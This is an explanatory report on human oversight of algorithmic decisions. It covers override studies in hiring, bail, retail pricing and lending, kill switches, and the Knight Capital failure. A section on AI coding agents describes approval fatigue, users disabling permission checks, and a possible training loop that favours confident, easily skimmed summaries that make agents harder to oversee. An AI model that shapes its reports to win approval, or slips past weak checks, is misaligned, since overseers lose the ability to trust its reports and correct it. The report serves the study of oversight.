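To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken an international survey of adult skills, so their test scores showed which decisions were right. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to receive either no recommendations or recommendations at one of three levels of accuracy, and told those who received them how accurate the recommendations were. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

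| Recommendations | Share followed | Decisions that were right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% right | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% right | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker recommendations spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% version, which fits the model. There is little evidence that they also made better decisions. The difference of one percentage point could easily be chance (*p* was about 0.5). They scored only about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline (*p* was 0.05 to 0.06).

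The recruiters whose recommendations were 85% accurate would have done much better to accept them all. They overrode about a quarter of them, and their final decisions were right only 74% of the time, so most of those overrides must have been mistakes. Even recruiters who knew that their recommendations were almost always right overrode about 15% of them. The experiment is therefore a poor argument for buying a less accurate system, because the 85% system on its own would have beaten every group except the one with near-perfect advice.

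### Corrections that miss the errors

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could correct its estimates, but their corrections made the estimates less accurate. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used nine facts about each of a set of American school pupils to predict how the pupil had ranked in a maths test. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, which they knew were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

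Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its estimate. The option to adjust raised that by seven percentage points and made people more confident in their answers. But the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 percentile ranks to 18.0, whereas quality control is supposed to reduce errors.

Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, so they weren't just approving them, but they corrected the inaccurate ones too little. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were at least 26 ranks off, compared with 64% of the rest, and their adjustments to that quarter were smaller. This is probably because they had only the facts the model had used. If a pupil's profile led the model to a wrong estimate, it probably misled them too. Underwriters who can telephone an employer have a better chance of finding such errors, and their overrides in real work may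 be better than these.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would filter out an AI's discriminatory recommendations. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking workers in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

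Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, about 55% of the time, while random choices would have matched the AI's 50% of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. It cost participants money, since most would have earned more by always following either AI. Yet even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that gap disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

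EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The break-even formula shows that, at the lender's 2% error rate, a reviewer who overturned right and wrong decisions equally often would spoil 49 correct decisions for every wrong one they fixed.

In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, people did follow biased advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants saw nothing in their files that justified rejecting the advice. Together, the studies suggest that how closely people follow a system depends heavily on the task, and that people who follow it less aren't necessarily catching its mistakes.

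In follow-up interviews, 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they never learned which decisions had been right. They also tended to put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. A lender that wants reviewers to catch discrimination would therefore have to tell them that doing so is part of their job.

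### Protection from blame

A recommendation can also change what reviewers risk by disagreeing. Albright (2025) studied this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges could already hear whether a defendant's risk score was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release defendants with low or moderate scores without money bail. Officials still calculated the scores the same way. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

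The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share of high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. The law now required judges to consider the scores, so part of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had used the scores in about 80% of earlier cases. With this taken into account, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

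Most judges already had the score, so new information probably doesn't explain why the recommendation changed their decisions. Albright argues that it reduced the blame they could expect for one kind of mistake. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the law recommended release. Albright infers this from a model and does not measure blame. Judges may also have wanted to do what the legislature asked, or to avoid the small effort of giving a reason for departing from the recommendation.

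Blame could affect an underwriter in the same way. Suppose the system refuses an applicant and the underwriter thinks the refusal is wrong. If the underwriter overrides it and the loan goes bad, everyone will know who approved the loan. If the underwriter lets a wrong refusal stand, probably nobody will find out. An underwriter who expects three times as much blame for a bad loan as for a wrong refusal will override only when more than 75% sure that the refusal is wrong. Managers can reduce this effect by judging underwriters on whether their reasons were sound when they decided, and by reviewing the refusals underwriters left in place as well as the ones they reversed.

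Whoever sets the cut-off for a recommendation therefore has considerable influence, even if reviewers make the final decision. Kentucky's system recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, though only 32% of defendants had previously received it. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to set the cut-off at a score of 4 instead of 14.

### AI agents that ask permission

AI agents have made this kind of review a routine part of software work. A coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, before it runs a command or changes a file. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people cannot keep this up, because they have their own task to finish and must also judge each step of a plan that moves faster than they can read. Most requests are harmless, so approving them becomes a habit, which the paper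 calls "approval fatigue".

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well, training may favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. That would make the next agent harder to oversee. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. This difference explains why the task is harder, but not why practice wouldn't help. Usage data suggest that many people adapt by asking for fewer checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of the company's coding agent have at some point switched off permission requests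 or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users who get permission requests approve 97% of them. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In a better test of carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

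The automatic check also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, so adding the testers' review to it would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful in real projects. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users largely chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

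Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The company still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the check missed 7% of deliberately constructed attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

People reject 39% of the same agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may just mean that the user changed their mind, but a plan at least gives the user a real choice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with developers, found that they also oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, drafting plans with them, watching them work and reviewing the result.

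*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action, and recommends requiring approval at set points that depend on how risky and reversible the action is. It also suggests relaxing the requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Past approvals are weak evidence of reliability. If an attentive reviewer saw 1,000 actions and objected to none, the true rate of dangerous actions could still be 0.3%. If the reviewer notices only 13.6% of dangerous actions, it could be 2.2%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly notes that when software learns from its users, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the person wants.

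*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that if an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the person is only being notified and has no control. It recommends measuring oversight by the errors people detect and how well they intervene, because having an approval button proves very little about whether oversight works.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

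The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the AI's wrong answer and could confirm or change their own verdict. After that, only 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be chance. Judging first also made people less accurate when the AI was right, because they had to decide without its good advice. Only 35% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 63% of those who saw the AI's answer first.

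Agudo and colleagues describe a more favourable result from an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group made their own predictions, saw the algorithm's, and then answered again. A lender could prevent an underwriter from simply switching to the algorithm's answer by recording the underwriter's judgement first and sending any disagreement to a second underwriter. This takes as long as deciding the application from scratch, so it suits a selection of files better than all 9,000.

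Planted errors are a good way to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's experiment tested reviewers this way and revealed a weakness that the 97% approval rate could not. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful by giving them more to find. Adding three faulty files to every 100 would raise the share of wrong decisions an underwriter sees from 2% to about 5%. None of these studies tested whether that works. The lender would also have to ensure that no planted file led to a payout. Reviewers who know that managers are counting their misses may look for planted errors instead of real ones.

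Another proposal is to require reasons for approvals as well as overrides. In Kentucky, only judges who departed from the recommendation had to explain themselves, which made agreeing easier. Requiring a reason either way would remove that difference, but Albright did not test this, and if "flight risk" is an acceptable reason, "agree with score" presumably would be too. A more specific question, such as which document confirms the applicant's income, is harder to answer without looking at the case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers what evidence would change their mind, but only in high-stakes cases, because people would soon have a stock answer to that too.

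A time limit can set a minimum for each file or a maximum for each session. A minimum stops reviewers from signing every 20 seconds, though it can't make them read. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent an extra ten seconds when they had weaker advice, with no clear improvement in their decisions. Short sessions have more support, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests. Managers can also watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer for more complicated files.

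Most experiments are too short to show how reviewers change over months. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with the effects of repeated use. They propose giving people access at different times. If some of the lender's underwriters began seeing the system's recommendations in January and others in June, the lender could compare experienced and new users in the same month. It could later withdraw the recommendations from some underwriters to see how well they decide alone.

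On these figures, the best option is to give people fewer but more doubtful cases. In the earlier example, a second model flagged 320 of the lender's 9,000 decisions, and 144 of those were wrong. An underwriter who corrects 60% of wrong decisions and overturns 2% of right ones would correct 86 and wrongly overturn about four. Reviewing the 320 would take 16 working days, compared with 450 for all 9,000. Flagged files may be harder to judge, but even if the underwriter overturned 20% of the right decisions, that would add up to only 35.

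A case is worth reviewing when there is a good chance of a costly mistake. Applicants close to the lender's 10% threshold are hard to judge, but the lender loses little by getting them wrong. A misread income that makes a 30% risk of default appear to be 5% matters far more, even though the score makes the case look clear-cut.

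## When overriding the system improves the result

An underwriter who overrides the lender's system may know something that isn't in its data, such as what an employer said on the phone, but may also bring back the mistakes that the lender automated its decisions to avoid. The break-even formula shows how good a reviewer has to be, but most of the experiments so far tested people on unfamiliar cases with little at stake. In most field studies of professionals who overrode systems in their ordinary work, overrides made the results worse on average, although some people and some kinds of override did better than the system.

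### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the most thorough of these studies, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

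The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge who releases only the safest-looking defendants will see little misconduct even if they predict it poorly. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compared the misconduct among those 80 with what there would have been among the 80 with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only over how many people to release will match it exactly, because both would release the same people. To beat the algorithm, a judge has to choose safer people to release than it would.

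Some of those 80 were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem again, and the researchers used the court's rota to get round it. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random and each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly all the defendants the algorithm would have released, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. At that point the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%, which is an estimate of the rate if every judge had followed the algorithm. They repeated this for other cut-off scores until they had a comparison for every judge.

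Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The finding about the algorithm is more certain, because at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the full range of possible outcomes beyond that.

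The line also suggests that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the people they did release. If so, the people they detained were safer on average than the people they released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance. For every 1,000 defendants, releasing everyone would have increased the number who committed misconduct from about 132 to 147, because 170 more people would have been free.

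The judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violence even if that meant more missed court dates. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

A more serious limitation is that the judges had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The results may therefore not apply to an underwriter who spends half an hour checking a file. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on such tools in criminal courts and found that judges often override them, but that there is little evidence on when this helps.

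### What the better judges did

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, and not just by luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For each percentage point worse than the algorithm a judge was predicted to do, based on the earlier cases, the judge did 0.69 points worse in the later ones.

They then put every judge with more than a 10% chance of being better than the algorithm in a stronger group, and the rest in a weaker one. Even with this loose division, the stronger group's overrides lowered the misconduct rate by 1.5 points, while the weaker group's raised it by 3.5 points.

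Stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct much. They were more willing to release people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

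Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. An underwriter who has just heard about a large default could make the same mistake with the next few applicants.

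The stronger judges would be hard to identify from their CVs. Years of experience and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so this difference could well be due to chance. In a survey, stronger judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

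### Prices, stock and hiring

Businesses can measure the effect of overrides more directly by blocking some of them and comparing profits. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report such a test at a car parts retailer. Merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that the tool has less sales history to learn from for newer products.

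Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole found a similar pattern in another study of a car-parts retailer, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. Managers overrode 48% of a model's recommendations about which parts to stock. The researchers judged that about four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistaken. Managers did better with new parts and parts with volatile demand.

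Forecasters' changes to sales forecasts have a better record. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, especially if the cut was large. People may be too hopeful about sales, in which case a firm could require more evidence for increases than for cuts.

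The largest experiments took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer whose algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can replace it with a deeper discount, but they must use the same one in every country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these changes at random without telling the managers. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

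They began by blocking only the half of the managers' price changes that looked worse in advance, on about 33,000 products. They ranked the changes by comparing the profit margin the company's forecasts predicted at the manager's price with the margin predicted at the algorithm's price. Blocking these changes raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit on the products rose by 237%. That percentage is large partly because the products had earned little at the managers' prices.

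A later test at Zalando blocked every override on about 650,000 products. This had no clear effect on profit overall, because the results varied with the quality of the override. Blocking the half that looked better in advance reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though that result could have been chance. Zalando could therefore use its own forecasts to decide which overrides to allow.

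Huelden and colleagues suggest that the good changes worked partly because managers could move a price further in a week than the algorithm was allowed to. If so, some of the managers' advantage came from limits people had placed on the algorithm. Each test lasted about two weeks, too short to show whether higher prices left the company with unsold clothes at the end of the season.

Zara, a fashion chain, had trouble getting managers to use a system that recommended clearance prices. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that by the winter of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores accepted only 61% of its recommendations, and franchise managers only 46%. The managers' median decision was to cut the price by about 20%, when the system's median recommendation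 was to leave it alone.

Before they had the system, managers cut prices whenever they expected stock to outlast the sale, and many kept doing so afterwards. The longer the stock looked likely to last, the more often they overrode the system. But a shop can earn more by leaving some stock unsold than by cutting the price until everything sells. The study measured how often managers followed the system, not what each override cost, so the evidence that overrides lost money comes mainly from the 2008 trial.

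Hiring managers did no better. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An earlier version of the paper reports that the test made new employees stay about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires from similar groups of applicants. The researchers did not control how often managers overrode the test, so other differences between managers could explain part of this result. The bail judges' skill had no clear link to how often they overrode the algorithm, so limiting the number of overrides would be a crude way to improve their decisions.

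### Managers who knew their staff

An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows that a system can perform worse when nobody may override it. Managers there had always assigned each case against a company to a legal analyst. In 2023 the agency tried an algorithm that assigned cases according to their complexity, their deadlines and the time each stage should take. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared the two methods with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

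The algorithm first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then deleted the lists of a randomly chosen group of analysts, and managers assigned those cases themselves, so managers and the algorithm had similar cases to assign. By the end of the year, analysts had finished about 40% of the cases that managers assigned. The rate was about five percentage points lower for the algorithm's 833 cases, which means roughly 42 fewer were finished on time. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so there was no sign that the quality of the work differed.

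Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. When a manager assigned the work, an experienced analyst's case was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced colleague's, compared with only about three points when the algorithm assigned it. Most of the algorithm's shortfall was in complex cases. The algorithm spread work evenly without considering analysts' strengths, and the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program.

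The evidence is modest. The five-point difference is statistically significant only by a lenient standard (*p* was 0.07 in one check), and only after the researchers adjusted for differences between cases and analysts. Managers also had fewer analysts than usual to assign work to, so they may have taken more care. The agency records its analysts' experience, so a better algorithm could have used it. Other things the managers knew, such as who writes well under pressure, would be much harder to record.

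The experiment also tested a gentler use of the software, in which the analyst's list showed a suggested completion date for some cases. Those cases were about four percentage points more likely to finish on time, and the benefit appeared mainly where managers had assigned the work. Some of the benefit may have come from analysts moving cases with suggested dates ahead of the others.

College advising leaves even more of the decision to people. At Georgia State University, a programme that ran from 2016 to 2020 used automated warnings to identify students who might drop out, and advisers then decided how to help. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines how the advisers made those decisions. The university assigned students to the programme at random, but the advisers chose whom to help and how, so the effect of their judgement is harder to isolate than in Peru. An adviser who learns that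 a student has lost a job can suggest a grant, but a warning about low marks doesn't show that money is the problem.

### When people have something to add

People are most likely to improve on a system when they have relevant information that it lacks. Peru's managers knew their analysts, and the stronger bail judges made better use of facts outside the score. The weaker judges had the same extra facts but still did worse than the algorithm. Extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions, so a lender needs to find out which kinds of information its underwriters use well.

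People also have an advantage with new products and in unusual situations, because a model has few past cases to learn from. A merchant, for example, may know that a popular new car will soon need replacement brakes. This advantage shrinks as sales data accumulate, so permission to override should have an end date. Otherwise, managers will still be correcting the brake forecast years later.

Incentives can lead even well-informed people to make bad overrides. At the car-parts retailer that FM magazine describes, independent shop owners wanted to tie up less cash in stock. When managers overrode the model, they reduced stock 37% of the time for independent shops, compared with only 7% for company-owned shops. Many of the parts they removed would probably have sold. A lender would have the same problem if its underwriters reported to a sales manager with a monthly target for new loans.

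Paying people for the right result does not solve the problem by itself. Zara's managers earned more when revenue rose, yet they kept cutting prices to clear stock. In 2011 the company began showing them the revenue measure the system was designed to maximise, with no clear effect. A year later it also showed each manager their own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then accepted about 9.5 percentage points more of the system's recommendations, relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

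The increase was largest among franchise managers who had followed the system least, while those who had followed it most now did so slightly less. Part of that pattern could be chance, since unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average. Zara also made the change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Still, people can do little with a number if they have nothing to compare it with. The lender could show each underwriter the default rate on loans they approved against the system's advice, next to the 10% rate at which such loans stop making money.

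### Rules for overriding

*Against Your Better Judgment*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, recommends that organisations limit people's changes to forecasts, require written reasons for them and check the results. The lender could apply the same principles by varying underwriters' powers according to what they have found.

| What the underwriter has found | Example | What they may do |
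|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Software misread a payslip | Correct the figure and have the system score the file again |
| New evidence | An employer confirms a permanent contract | Override alone for small loans, with a colleague for large ones |
| A recent change | The town's largest employer is closing | Override until a set date, when an analyst reviews the rule |
| Another view of the same facts | The applicant changes jobs often | Leave the decision alone and send the idea to the analysts |

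The last rule will sometimes stop an underwriter who is right. But the model's training data include many thousands of people who change jobs often, and the analysts can check how those people repaid. If the underwriter has noticed a real pattern, the lender can then use it for every applicant.

For each override, the log should record the system's score and decision, the underwriter's decision, the reason, and the evidence for it. Underwriters have to write the reason before anyone knows how the loan turned out, because a good explanation is easy to find afterwards. Entries should be specific enough for the lender to check, such as "employer confirmed contract by phone" rather than "seems reliable".

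If an underwriter approves someone the system refused, the lender can eventually see whether the loan made money, but if the underwriter refuses someone the system approved, there is no outcome to check because no loan was made. The lender can get some of those missing outcomes by blocking some overrides at random, as Zalando did.

For instance, if underwriters refuse 540 applicants a year that the system had approved, the lender could lend to a random quarter of them (135 people) anyway, leaving out large loans and any case where the underwriter suspected fraud or found that the applicant couldn't afford the repayments. If 20% of the 135 defaulted, they would cost the lender 40,500, but the result would show fairly clearly that the underwriters were right. Refusing the other 405 would have saved 121,500. If only 8% defaulted, the lender would learn that the underwriters were costing it money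 and denying people loans they could repay.

Good overrides can also improve the system. Suppose underwriters approve 60 seasonal workers whom the system each gave a 14% chance of default, and only four default. The model may overestimate the risk for people whose pay drops every winter. But even if 14% were correct, four or fewer would default about 6% of the time, so the analysts would want more cases before changing the model. The 60 were also the seasonal workers the underwriters trusted most, and others may be riskier. The lender could start by referring all seasonal workers to an underwriter, then approve some of them automatically once it had more results. As with past approvals, the analysts should train the model on whether these borrowers repaid, not on what the underwriters decided.

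### Small samples and fairness

It is hard to identify the people who should be allowed to override, even though restricting overrides to them is an obvious policy when only 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm. The 62 judges averaged about 610 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues still considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to rate a particular judge.

An underwriter at the lender would have far fewer cases. When the five underwriters reviewed the 320 decisions that a second model had flagged, they made about 90 overrides a month, or 18 each. If half of those overrides were approvals of people the system had refused, each underwriter would make about 108 such loans a year. If the true default rate were 10%, the rate measured on one underwriter's loans for the year would usually fall between 4% and 16%. Managers could easily punish one underwriter and promote another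 because of luck, and they would have to wait two years for the results.

A fairer estimate combines the underwriter's own record with the team's average:

estimate = *w* × own default rate + (1 − *w*) × team's default rate.

The weight *w* is *v* / (*v* + *r*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of true default rates between underwriters, *n* is the number of loans, and *r* is the variance of a single outcome, which is 0.1 × 0.9 for a default rate of 10%. The table assumes that the team's average default rate is 10%, that underwriters' true rates typically differ from it by three percentage points, and that 16% of one underwriter's loans have defaulted.

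| Loans with known outcomes | Weight on own record | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (three months) | 21% | 11.3% |
| 108 (one year) | 52% | 13.1% |
| 432 (four years) | 81% | 14.9% |

After a year's loans, the best estimate is that this underwriter loses the lender about 93 per loan. That is a good reason to have a colleague confirm the underwriter's overrides for a while, but a weak one for taking away the right to override. Managers can also group overrides by reason and combine the records of all five underwriters. With five reasons, each reason would have only about 108 loans a year, as each underwriter does, but its record would keep growing when staff leave.

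Scoring people by outcomes can also be unfair to those who take the hardest cases. In Peru, managers gave the complex files to experienced analysts, so ranking analysts by cases finished would have penalized the experienced ones. The lender has to assign files at random or compare each underwriter's results with results on similar files. Otherwise, underwriters will soon learn to avoid difficult files.

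Applicants may object that their chances depend on which underwriter opens their file. If only two of the five underwriters may override the system on new evidence, the other three need a quick way to pass cases to them, so that an applicant with a letter from a new employer gets the same consideration whoever opens the file first.

People might also override a system because they think it treats some groups unfairly. In the bail study, only about a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller gaps, so choosing people for their accuracy need not make decisions less fair. The lender would still have to check who benefits from its overrides. If underwriters mostly overturn refusals for applicants who phone to argue, those who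 accept a refusal will lose out even when their finances are just as good.

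## Stopping the system and taking over

An override corrects only one decision, so if a fault is producing wrong decisions faster than people can find them, somebody has to halt the system and decide cases another way until the system is repaired. A kill switch halts the system at once, and a fallback is the arrangement for deciding cases in the meantime.

### A stop procedure

An emergency leaves little time to work out who may do what, so the example lender writes it down beforehand.

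| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | Payouts that don't match approvals, an unexplained jump in approvals, impossible data in many files, or loss of the screens that staff use to watch the system |
| Who may order it? | Any underwriter or analyst on duty, without asking first |
| What halts? | New automated decisions, unsent letters and unpaid loans |
| Who decides cases meanwhile? | The five underwriters, who take urgent applications first |
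| What do people check before restarting? | The cause, the repair, a set of test files and every decision since the fault began |
| Who may restart it? | The credit manager, once a validator agrees |

A kill switch can't undo what has already happened. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. But the firm still owns the shares it has already bought, and somebody has to decide what to do with them. Likewise, the lender can hold a payout before sending it but can't easily recall it afterwards.

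A trading firm can use a combination of switches and procedures to stop its system, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them, according to *Kill functionality* (2017), a note from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. A partial stop does less damage, but it is safe only if staff know where the fault is. If the lender's web form was garbling incomes, for example, the lender could halt applications from that form and keep deciding the rest.

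Staff rarely know for certain that something is wrong, so they also need to know how sure to be before they stop the system. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is greater than

cost of the stop / loss the stop would prevent.

Suppose an analyst suspects that the system has begun approving people it should refuse. On a normal day it approves 275 of 500 applicants, refuses 175 and refers 50. If those 175 each have a 30% chance of default, approving them loses the lender an average of 600 each, or 105,000 a day. Stopping the system for a day delays 275 approvals. If a tenth of those applicants borrow elsewhere and each would have earned the lender 200, the stop costs 5,500. If managers also count a day's wait as a cost of 10 for each of the 500 applicants, the total is 10,500.

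The analyst should therefore stop the system if there is more than a 10% chance of such a fault. Under that rule, most stops could be unnecessary, and if managers criticise people for false alarms, staff will soon stop the system too rarely. This is also why junior staff need the authority to act alone.

By the same calculation, stopping the system is sometimes the wrong response. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the system makes nine more wrong decisions a day. Even at 600 each, those errors cost 5,400, less than stopping the system would. The lender would do better to refer more cases while analysts look for the cause.

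### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings on the firm's collapse. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete, and in 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program. In 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers.

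When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones and made more than 4 million trades. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

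| When | What happened | Human task that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter and did not retest Power Peg | Testing |
| Late July 2012 | A technician missed a server, and no second person checked the work | Independent checking |
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Staff received 97 automated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Monitoring, because Knight had not set the emails up as alerts |
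| From 9:30 | Senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit | Setting limits, because nobody had connected this one to an automatic stop |
| During the 45 minutes | Technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading | Stopping, because they had no guidance on when to disconnect |
| During the 45 minutes | They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then ran Power Peg too | Recovery, because they went back to a version without knowing it was safe |

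The technicians' last mistake, going back to the previous version, was easy to make because that is often the sensible fix for a bad update. It would have done no further harm if they had disconnected the router before looking for the cause.

The people watching also had poor tools. Knight's risk screen raised no alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so viewers had to remember them. The account that was filling up held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

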